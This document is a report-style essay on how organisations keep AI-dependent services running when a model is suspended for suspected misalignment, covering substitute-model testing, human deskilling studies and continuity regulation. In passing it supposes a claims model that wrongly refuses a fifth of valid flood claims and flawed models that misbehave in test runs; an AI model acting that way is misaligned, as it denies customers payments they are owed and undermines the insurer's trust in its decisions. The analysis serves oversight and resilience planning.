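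Passing a test can make it much less likely that a substitute has the flaw. Suppose the insurer initially puts that chance at 55%, and believes that a flawed model would misbehave in at least 2% of test runs. A model with a 2% rate would complete 150 independent runs without an incident only about 5% of the time. If the substitute completes 150 clean runs, the chance that it has the flaw falls to about 6%. After 300, it is about 0.3%. These figures apply only if the test cases resemble the situations that provoke the behaviour in live work, and repeating one case 300 times is much weaker evidence than running 300 different ones.

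The insurer should decide before the test what result it will accept. Otherwise, with thousands of claims waiting, its managers may find reasons to accept whatever rate the substitute shows. The insurer also needs to repeat the test when the provider updates the model, since a new version may have a flaw that the old one lacked.

Both models may fail on some cases, however the insurer divides the work between them. Chen shows that no method of choosing between models' answers can be right on a larger share of cases than the share that at least one model gets right, and that a single set of marked questions is enough to estimate this limit. If both models fail on six of 200 representative flood claims, the insurer can be 95% confident that both would fail on between 1.1% and 6.4% of all such claims. If it can identify those claims in advance, it should send them straight to its adjusters.

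## Whether people can still do the work after relying on AI

If every available model gets certain claims wrong, the insurer's adjusters have to decide them. But some adjusters may not have decided a claim without the agent for years, and others never have.

An organisation can lose its human fallback in three ways. Experienced staff can get worse at work they no longer practise, which is deskilling in the strict sense. People who joined after the model arrived may never learn the work. The organisation may also cut the jobs and stop updating the procedures, leaving nobody to call on. An insurance adjuster who is out of practice may regain the skill within days of a suspension, but a recruit who never learned to assess flood damage may need a year of training.

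Even if nobody forgets how to do the work, newcomers gradually replace experienced staff. If 12% of the adjusters leave each year and the insurer replaces them, 47% of the team will never have worked without the agent after five years, and 72% after ten. A fallback that depends on veterans, like the senior doctors who coped without their pathology system, is lost as they retire.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

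Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this problem can get worse as machines improve. In the industrial plants she mainly wrote about, designers automated the tasks they could and left operators to do the rest, watch the machine, and take over when it failed. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because the machine usually fails when something unusual has happened. But operators get less practice, because the machine now does the routine work.

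People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who only watches an automated process does neither. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had gained by running the process by hand, which the next generation would not have. The most reliable machines may therefore require the most spending on training, because people step in least often.

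The insurer's agent fits this pattern. It decides routine claims and refers unusual ones to adjusters, who stay in practice on the unusual claims but lose their feel for routine ones. If the insurer suspends the agent for suspected misalignment, the adjusters also have to work out which of its past decisions were wrong. Nobody did that job before the agent arrived, so even the most experienced adjusters have no earlier practice to draw on.

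Adjusters have more time than plant operators, who may have only minutes to respond to an alarm. An adjuster can reread the policy or ask a colleague. Adjusters at the insurer who had lost skill would therefore take longer, which managers can see, but they would also make some wrong decisions that managers may not notice.

### Polish doctors without their software

The best-known evidence that using AI erodes people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better protection against cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on or off automatically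 according to the date.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before it became available and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

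The patients changed between the two periods, which may explain some of the fall. Their median age dropped from 62 to 59, and doctors find fewer adenomas in younger people. But the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and doctors find more adenomas in men. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the effect did not shrink. Their adjusted estimate implies a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to about 21.5%. They could not adjust fully for the reason for each examination, because the records of more than a third of patients did not include it.

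The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. All 19 doctors got the software, so a decline with some other cause would look the same in the data. The study also compares autumn with winter. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the result as a "signal", the review's term for a finding that rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations.

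Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) summarise the published objections to the colonoscopy study in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The study does not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the fall was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Margondai and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, advanced adenomas are usually larger, and a doctor whose attention has slipped would probably miss small growths first.

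The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news site, that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, and was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled people are affected. But some centres' initial rates will have been high partly by luck, and those rates would tend to fall with or without the software.

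The doctors also still did nearly half their examinations without the software. After the first 100 examinations at each centre, which the researchers excluded, they performed 734 with it and 648 without it. Three months is also a short time in which to forget a skill used for decades. If the fall was real, the doctors had more likely changed their habits than lost their skill, for example by searching less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. Budzyń and colleagues also describe a possible effect on behaviour. A bad habit may be quicker to correct than a lost skill, but extra practice alone might not correct it.

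### A later test in Norway

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more:

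| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, so the trial found no lasting improvement either.

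This result weakens the Polish finding but does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval is still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors had not measurably benefited from the software, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

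The two studies also counted different things, and the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, much of the benefit of detection software came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors who lose the software mainly overlook very small growths, the Norwegian study would miss most of the effect that the Polish study could detect.

Doctors in both countries still did every examination themselves, with or without marks on the screen. An adjuster whose agent decides claims from start to finish gives up far more of the work.

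### Learning with the answer at hand

Several recent experiments gave people an AI assistant and then removed it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, which recruited 1,222 Americans online for sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems without AI.

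| Task | People analysed | Share solved alone, after using AI | Share solved alone, without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers chose people by a test taken before the AI was available, and the difference shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

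Some of each gap came from people giving up. In the reading task, those who had used AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for those who hadn't. Even if they would have answered all the extra skipped questions correctly, skipping would explain only about half of the 13-point gap. Participants were paid the same regardless of how well they did, so they didn't lose money by skipping. Adjusters can't skip claims as freely, though they can put them off.

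How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the more motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for hints.

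Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to influence whether people used help by charging points for it. They had 124 people put six objects in the right order from a set of clues. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, some people could spend either a few points or more to learn where one object belonged, while others had no help. All groups were about equally accurate when they later worked alone. But those who had been able to get help for a few points took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for those charged more points.

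The evidence that cheap help slowed learning is weak. On a measure combining speed and accuracy, the cheap-help group improved less than the group without help, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. People who requested help also did worse afterwards than people who did not, though they may have been weaker to begin with. Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent thinking for themselves mattered, and that the number of requests had no clear effect after accounting for that share.

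In the same study, predictions of people's later unaided performance, based on their performance in the middle phase, were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who had not. An insurer that judges its adjusters by how well they work with the agent would likewise overestimate how well they would work without it during a suspension.

Programmers show a similar pattern. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools with or without AI. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that AI lowered their average score on a later quiz. Those who asked the AI for explanations still learned the material, while those who had it write or repair their code scored far lower. Wu and colleagues add that the developers with AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors. People need these skills to check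 the work a suspended coding agent left behind.

### What short sessions can and cannot show

People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Those who had worked without AI simply had more recent practice and were used to making an effort. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how newcomers fail to learn a skill than of how experienced people lose one.

Short sessions could overstate or understate the lasting effect of relying on AI. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, when they may have been annoyed or still expecting quick answers, and the effect might have worn off by the next day. But if a recruit misses a little practice each day by copying answers, the shortfall after three years could be much larger than any of these gaps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether the effect fades or accumulates.

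Longer studies suggest that the effect is mixed. In an experiment Yao describes, high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but their grades in exams without AI fell by 17%. Students whose AI tutor gave hints improved in practice without the loss in exams. In another experiment, patent lawyers used AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had not had AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Likewise, an insurer's recruits could include several who cannot do the work without this showing in the group's averages.

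In his own study, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers solve problems and compete for ratings, and nothing stops them from using AI. Yao could not see who used it, so he looked for likely signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. He then linked some users to two international contests that ban AI and are supervised in person.

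Among users who did not appear in those contests, a trace one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among those who did appear, the relationship was not significant. For users who started in the AI era and reached the university contest, a shift towards AI-like practice was associated with higher team scores, though this fell just short of statistical significance.

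Yao suggests that the supervised qualifying rounds admitted people who had used AI to practise harder and excluded those who had relied on it to do the work for them. This is plausible, but first-attempt success can also be a sign of talent, and the shift in practice did not coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The study is better evidence for testing people without AI than for any estimate of how much skill they lose by using it.

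Trainees can also lose practice when an expert uses a machine to do work they would have helped with. Yao cites research on robotic surgery, where the senior surgeon controls the robot from a console and trainees have less to do. The approved ways of learning stopped working, though some trainees found other ways. If the insurer's AI agent handles all but the difficult claims and senior adjusters take all of those, junior adjusters will have no claims to learn on.

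### When the assistant stopped at work

Evidence from workplaces is more encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 human customer-support agents at a software company. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies during customer chats. It raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% among the less skilled and less experienced.

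The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours. During large outages, staff still finished chats 15–25% faster than before they started using it. The improvement was small when the outage came one month after they started and larger after three months, which would fit with staff learning from the assistant. Only staff who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement.

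These estimates are uncertain because outages were rare. Taken literally, they imply that staff worked faster without the assistant, since chats were only 10–15% shorter when it was running. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that customers may have asked different kinds of questions during outages. They also had no measure of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so some of the shorter chats may have been worse.

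Support staff who followed the assistant most closely learned the most, whereas people who asked GPT-5 for answers to fraction problems did worst. A likely explanation is that the support staff had to use each suggestion in a live conversation and could see how the customer responded, while someone who copies an answer sees only that it was right.

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, which tested on a national scale how people work after losing it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the public work of software developers in Italy with that of developers in Austria, France and Spain, using data on more than 36,000 people. It found no significant change in the overall quantity or quality of Italian developers' output over the first four working days of the ban. However, they closed fewer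 reported problems. On an average day about 1.4% of developers closed one, and the ban reduced this by 0.45 percentage points. Less experienced developers produced slightly more, perhaps because ChatGPT's errors had been slowing them down.

Four days is too short to see much of a software project. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months, including the whole four-week ban. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They also found that novices had gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, which conflicts with the shorter study. The two teams also used different measures and comparison countries, so the length of the studies may not fully explain the conflict.

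Even a 6.4% loss is small, and developers had ways to avoid a larger one. The ban left GitHub Copilot and other chatbots available, and searches for tools for getting around national blocks jumped. The Italian episode is therefore partly evidence that people switch to another AI product when they can, and weaker evidence of how they would work without any.

### Four days without any language model

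*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a complete withdrawal by asking ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to work for four days without language models and keep a diary. Participants underestimated how long tasks would take. Some worked overtime, accepted a lower standard or waited until the study ended, and one gave up on organising information. Participants hesitated to ask other people for help because they did not want to be a burden, though two found human help more useful than a model's.

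All ten participants said that language models had hindered their skills. One, a junior developer, said he could not even "catch a bug". Another had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and said she would not have joined the study if one had been due that week. This suggests that people may volunteer for a trial without AI only when they have an easy week, so the trial could understate the difficulties of a real suspension.

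Oh and colleagues warn against treating these problems as a loss of skill. People had arranged their work around instant help, and their schedules no longer left time to work more slowly. Participants also said they understood their work better without AI and felt more ownership of it. The study had no comparison group and did not measure the quality of anyone's work, so it cannot show whether people had lost the ability to work without AI or only the habit. Either would have much the same effect on a backlog in the first few days of a suspension.

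### Light use and deep delegation

In the workplace studies, people still did most of the job themselves. Support staff adopted only 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average. If an adjuster with 2,000 claims a year took 38% of her decisions from a model, she would still make 1,240 herself, but she would make only 40 if an AI agent decided all but 2% of the claims.

The adjuster also sees less of the work. A support worker reads every AI suggestion and every customer's reply, so she can learn from each chat. When an AI agent closes a claim by itself, the adjuster sees how it was handled only if she opens the file, and she has little reason to.

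The users in the early studies had also learned their jobs before AI arrived. ChatGPT had been on the market for four months when Italy blocked it, so few developers could have depended on it for long. A firm whose staff had all used coding agents since starting their careers could lose much more in a ban, and nobody could predict that loss from the Italian results.

Technology does not always weaken the skills it replaces. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. They hypothesize that generative AI might differ because it composes the whole answer as well as doing the arithmetic. Pupils in the calculator studies still had to decide what to calculate, whereas an adjuster who only approves an agent's decisions no longer has to decide how to assess a claim.

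None of these studies covers an organisation that has dismissed the people who did the work. The centres in Poland and Norway kept their doctors, and the software company kept its support staff. Managers don't need an experiment to measure what such an organisation has lost, because they can count how many people have done the job and check when someone last updated the manual. But they need to do so before a suspension, since hiring may take months.

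### Reserving some of the work

Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short time in each shift. The insurer could similarly reserve some claims for adjusters to decide without the agent. Suppose it has 20 adjusters who can each decide ten claims a day by hand, for the total of 200 a day in the earlier example. If it reserves 50 of its 1,000 daily claims, each adjuster decides two or three a day, which takes a quarter of the working day. This practice also produces useful work, because those claims would need a decision anyway.

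Random selection would give adjusters too little practice on rare claims. If a type of flood damage accounts for 1% of claims, it will appear among the 50 claims reserved each day about once every two days, and each adjuster will see about five cases a year. The insurer can supplement these with closed claims for which it knows the right outcome. It should also keep some simple claims for recruits, even though the agent handles those best, because people usually learn on simple cases first.

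The insurer can use reserved work to tell whether the team is getting worse, provided somebody checks the decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, it needs about 1,060 checked claims from each of two periods, which takes 21 working days of reserved claims per period. Judging one adjuster this way would take about two years per period. Because a team average can hide people who cannot cope, the insurer also needs to test each person separately on difficult claims without AI.

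The Polish study suggests that reserved work alone may not be enough to maintain people's skills. The doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without AI, a far larger share than any insurer would reserve, yet their detection rate may have fallen. If the cause was less careful searching, staff need feedback on what they missed as well as more cases, because an adjuster who never learns that she overlooked an exclusion is likely to overlook it again.

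The insurer can also change how the agent helps. An adjuster could record her own decision before the agent shows its recommendation, or trainees could get hints and explanations instead of finished drafts during their first year. The results on hints support this, though they come mostly from schoolwork and puzzles. Both changes slow down ordinary work, and they only help where an adjuster still handles the claim, not where the agent decides it by itself.

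### Rehearsing a takeover

Pilots have long had to take over from automation, and their experience suggests which skills to rehearse. In a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to handle the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Margondai and colleagues call aviation research the best-established template for what automation does to people's skills.

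For a claims adjuster, filling in the claim form and issuing the payment are the equivalent of handling the aircraft, and she will probably remember how to do them. She is more likely to have lost the habit of asking what is missing from a file, or of noticing that a plumber's report contradicts the customer's account. A drill that only checks whether staff can log in and process a straightforward claim would therefore test the skills they are least likely to have forgotten.

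A better drill would give adjusters claims that the agent has half finished, some with planted errors, and ask them to work out what has happened and what to do next. It would also have them review a sample of the agent's closed decisions, since nobody has experience of that work from before the agent was introduced. The insurer can test a substitute model on the same files to compare its people with its second provider.

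Drills need to last long enough that people can't get through them by putting work off. The Korean participants got through four days partly by postponing tasks, and adjusters can do the same in a one-day drill. The insurer should count every postponed claim as undone and include claims that somebody must settle that day. It can run the drill with a few adjusters at a time so that customers don't wait. If it chooses them at random and without notice, managers can't send only their best people.

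Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, and rehearsal has the same limit. She recommended teaching general methods as well as responses to particular failures. The insurer could, for example, train adjusters to rebuild a claim from the original documents, whatever the agent did to it. That method also works when the provider has not yet explained why it suspended the model.

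The insurer should then update its continuity plan to reflect the results. If only 12 of the 20 adjusters pass a test without AI, it can count on 120 claims a day instead of 200. That is enough for its 80 urgent claims but only 40 others, and fewer if the 12 also have to supervise the eight who failed.

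## Whether organisations prepare without being required to

Drills, a second model and a working set of rules all cost money, even in years when no model is suspended. Some people argue that organisations can decide for themselves how much to spend on them. If an insurer's claims service stops, the insurer pays the overtime, handles the complaints and loses customers, so it has good reason to protect itself as long as protection costs less than it saves. Others argue that organisations will spend too little, because customers bear part of the loss and unused capacity looks wasteful.

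### Who pays when the service stops

In an earlier example, preparation cost the insurer £60,000 a year and saved £580,000 per suspension, including £400,000 from avoiding a four-week stoppage. If a suspension happens once every eight years, preparation saves an average of £72,500 a year, so it is worth the £60,000. But suppose customers bear half of the £400,000 stoppage cost, because they have to borrow for repairs while they wait. The insurer then saves only £380,000 per suspension, or £47,500 a year, and has no financial reason to prepare. Yet the insurer and its customers together would be £12,500 a year better off if the insurer prepared.

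Even when preparation is worth the money for the insurer, it may not benefit the manager who approves it. If the chance of a suspension is one in eight each year, a manager who stays for three years has a 67% chance of spending £180,000 on preparation that goes unused in that time.

Competition corrects some of this, since customers who wait too long may leave. But customers cannot see an insurer's continuity plan when they choose a policy. If several insurers use the same model, a suspension also delays all their customers at once, and those customers may have no better insurer to switch to.

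Some companies check their dependence on an AI provider without being required to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, who returned within days. Inc.'s *Companies Eye OpenAI Alternatives as Tech Hedge* reports that leaders at the retailer Walmart met afterwards and concluded that their internal platform could cope because it could use different models. The head of Aviatrix, a cloud-networking company, asked his staff whether his company could cope too and learned that they already used other models. OpenAI's competitors quickly offered themselves as backups.

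The June suspension seems to have had a similar effect. Wieczorek, the GuidePoint executive, told IT Brew that many people were now planning "better than what they ever did", though he gave no figures and his company sells security services. These examples show that a scare gets managers' attention, but they are weaker evidence that companies prepare. A company with access to another model may not have tested switching to it, and one that found itself unprepared would be less likely to tell a reporter.

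### What supervisors and surveys have found

The best evidence comes from APRA, which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined a group of large firms that were trying out or introducing AI in work such as sorting claims, processing loan applications and detecting fraud (APRA, 2026). Some relied heavily on one provider for several uses. Few had shown robust contingency planning or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider.

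APRA gives no percentages and chose the firms itself, so its findings can't provide a national rate. But its staff questioned the firms in detail, which makes the findings more reliable than answers to a questionnaire. The findings also suggest that firms were unprepared because they tended to treat AI as "just another technology", and because boards relied too much on vendors' presentations without examining how a model's unpredictable behaviour could affect critical operations.

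British figures show how much firms rely on the same suppliers, but they are old. The Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of surveyed firms used AI and that outside suppliers provided a third of all uses. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), but this doesn't measure how much work firms gave them. The Bank of England planned another survey for 2026.

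A firm without a fallback may have made a sensible choice if it hardly uses AI. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. An insurer that is trying out a model on a few claims loses little if the model is suspended. But it may expand the trial each year without ever reconsidering whether it needs a fallback. In the same survey, 49% of insurers had a policy on AI, up from a quarter in 2023, but such a policy need not include a fallback.

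Many organisations may not know how they would switch a model off. ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, and some of their employers may have one. Among the other respondents, about a fifth reported a regularly tested process. More than half of all respondents (56%) did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. The poll asked about stopping AI, which is easier than replacing it, so the share with a tested fallback is probably smaller.

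Vendors' surveys add little. Keepit, which sells data backup, surveyed 301 IT decision-makers in six countries. CFOtech UK's *Keepit survey finds gap in AI disaster recovery plans* (2026) reports that 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but Campus Technology's *Enterprises Say They Are Ready for Agentic AI Failures* (2026) reports that 52% had doubts about this. At least 46% must have given both answers, which suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Keepit also stresses that only 32% test their plans every month, but few regulators would require such frequent testing. Moreover, a company that can restore all its data may still have no model to process it.

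None of these surveys reports what share of organisations have a written fallback for each important use of AI, or what share have tested it. Those two figures would settle whether organisations prepare without being required to. APRA's findings and ISACA's poll both suggest that few organisations have tested their fallbacks.

### What the law already requires

The most detailed duties apply to finance. The European Union (2022) adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has bound most EU financial firms since January 2025. It covers computing services that support a "critical or important" function, which would probably include the model behind an insurer's claims decisions. A firm must be able to leave the supplier of such a service without disrupting its own business, breaking other rules or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must document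 an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data.

The plan must cover more than a supplier's collapse. According to Orbiq, which publishes a template for such plans, the events listed in DORA include a decline in quality and a material risk in how the service is deployed. A firm that suspected its model was misaligned could reasonably treat the suspected misalignment as a material risk of this kind.

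European bank supervisors have started to apply these duties to AI. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, says that more than 85% of the large banks the ECB supervises use AI. He points out that generative models often come from a few large companies, which raises concerns about lock-in and exit. He also wants banks to have tested contingency options for the cloud services behind critical functions. ECB Banking Supervision warns that geopolitical tension could interrupt services from outside the EU, as the US order did in June.

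Since 31 March 2025, British law has required banks and insurers to be able to keep each important business service within its impact tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption. Firms can choose how to do this. An insurer with a tolerance of 48 hours, for example, can use a second model, fixed rules, adjusters or a mixture. The PRA also expects firms to have tested exit plans for important outsourcing, but it says so in a supervisory statement, which has less legal force than a rule.

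The EU's AI Act applies to more kinds of organisation but covers fallbacks in less detail. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can override them or stop them safely. Article 15 lists technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to make a system robust, but does not require it. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it. The article does not require the organisation to have a replacement.

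These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The benefits office in the earlier example would therefore have to comply from December 2027. The high-risk rules probably would not cover the insurer's home-insurance agent, because in insurance they apply only to pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

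Guidance often goes further than the law. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers, and a way to deactivate systems that behave outside their intended use. EIOPA's guidance on AI governance includes fallback plans, according to the consultancy Iason (2025). APRA's letter says that firms need credible fallbacks wherever AI supports critical operations. It is harder to ignore because APRA threatens enforcement against firms that manage AI risks badly.

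| Source of the duty | Legal force | What it asks for | Does it ask whether the fallback has the same flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding on most EU financial firms | Tested exit plans and identified alternatives | No, though service to clients must keep its quality |
| UK resilience rules | Binding on banks, insurers and some others | Important services stay within their impact tolerance | No |
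| EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk uses from December 2027 or August 2028 | People can stop the system; backup plans are optional | No |
| APRA's letter | A supervisor's expectations, backed by binding standards | Credible fallbacks and workable substitutes | Not directly |
| NIST's AI framework | Voluntary | Contingency processes and a way to deactivate AI | No |

### Continuity rules and a suspect model

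DORA provides for an orderly exit by requiring contracts for critical services to include a transition period during which the supplier "will continue providing the respective functions", as Unified Compliance quotes Article 30. A developer that withdraws a model for suspected misalignment cannot honour that clause without serving the model it distrusts. If the insurer suspects the model, it won't want to keep using it for another six months. An exit plan that relies on the transition period could therefore satisfy the contract rules and still fail on the first day of a suspension.

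A fallback can also pass a continuity test despite having the same flaw as the model it replaces. The European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), which adds detail to DORA, requires firms to assess whether they can maintain their critical functions. Suppose the insurer suspends a model that refuses a fifth of valid flood claims and switches to a rival model that does the same. The rival decides 1,000 claims a day within the 48-hour limit, so it passes a test of speed and volume. A supervisor could object that DORA also protects the quality of the service, but only after somebody noticed the refusals.

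APRA comes closest to requiring a check. It expects firms to consider failures that affect the whole system, to ask whether a substitute is credible, and to understand how their models behave. Together, these expectations could cover a flaw that several developers' models share, but APRA's letter does not mention misalignment or specify what a firm should test.

A regulator that wanted to go further would struggle to write the rule. The FSB, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, concluded in 2025 that practices for identifying and addressing misaligned AI "are not well developed", and it could not suggest specific indicators for supervisors to collect. Its definition of misalignment also includes outputs that break a firm's rules because the model invented a fact, so a bank could report that it had checked its fallback for misalignment when it had only counted factual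 errors.

Continuity rules may even discourage a justified suspension. An insurer that stops a suspect model and exceeds its impact tolerance has to explain the breach to its supervisor, but if it keeps the model running it has nothing to explain until something goes wrong. The PRA's exception for doubtful data offers some protection, but an insurer that had seen only a few odd incidents could not be sure that the exception applied. For high-risk uses, the AI Act's duty to suspend has the opposite effect. From December 2027, a benefits office could therefore be legally required to stop its model even if that left 9,000 cases a day undecided.

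A more practical rule would require the insurer to explain how it would test a fallback once it knew the flaw, who would do the work, and what would run in the meantime. If writing and running the test cases takes three days, for example, the plan could limit the new model to drafts during that time. The insurer can rehearse this with an invented flaw, and a supervisor can check the rehearsal without having to certify that any model is aligned.

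### The case against a mandate

The most obvious objection is cost, which is hardest on small firms because much of it is fixed. If the insurer spends £60,000 a year on a second provider and handles 365,000 claims, it pays 16p a claim. A small insurer with 20 claims a day would pay more than £8 a claim for the same arrangement. It would also get less for the money, because two adjusters can decide 20 claims a day by hand. A law requiring every organisation to keep a second provider would make this firm buy a worse fallback than the adjusters it already has.

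This is a good argument against prescribing the fallback, but a weaker one against prescribing the result. A firm could meet a British-style tolerance for disruption with two trained adjusters. DORA also makes some allowance for size. Firms must test their exit plans, but the criteria take account of their size and risk, and some smaller firms follow a simplified framework for managing risk. Those smaller firms must still identify which critical functions depend on outside suppliers. Doing so costs little and would reveal a hidden dependence on one model.

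Opponents also expect firms to produce documents instead of working fallbacks. Copla, a company quoted in FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, says most financial institutions assume that termination rights and a notice period satisfy DORA. A firm can then have the legal right to end a service but no way to move it elsewhere. Copla has a commercial interest in saying this, but APRA's findings are similar. Most of the firms APRA examined accepted that existing standards applied to AI, but few had put them into practice.

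Supporters of mandates can read the same findings as a case for stricter inspection. The rules had also not fully taken effect when APRA did its review. MinterEllison's *APRA's AI letter* (2026) advised firms to bring their main AI providers into line with Australia's supplier requirements before a deadline of 1 July 2026, months after the review. A supervisor can make it harder for firms to comply only on paper by asking for the results of the last failover, including how many claims the substitute got wrong, or by choosing the day of a drill.

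A mandate could also create new weaknesses. The FSB warns that relying on too many providers makes a firm's systems more complex and harder to manage. Insurers might all name the same second provider and count on the same spare capacity. A supervisor could discover this by collecting their plans. The Bank of England has asked a group of industry and outside experts to examine concentration among model providers.

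Some regulators prefer general rules. Machado says the ECB does not "supervise technologies", only how banks use them. British MPs think this approach has left too much undone. Maddock-Jones, in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*, reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee accused all three institutions of exposing the public to potentially serious harm. According to the article's summary, firms have "little practical clarity". Regulators could address much of that complaint without a new law by explaining how existing duties apply when a model is suspended.

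### Making organisations pay for delay

Governments could instead make organisations bear the losses that now fall on others. If the insurer had to compensate customers for the £200,000 that a stoppage costs them, preparation would again save it £72,500 a year. It would then have a reason to spend the £60,000 and could choose the cheapest fallback.

Compensation works best for losses that people can measure and prove, such as interest on a late payment. It does less for a patient who dies while a clinic is without its triage model, or for a customer who never learns that a fallback wrongly refused her claim. A firm close to bankruptcy may also disregard the risk of owing compensation it could never pay. The case for a duty to prepare is stronger in these situations.

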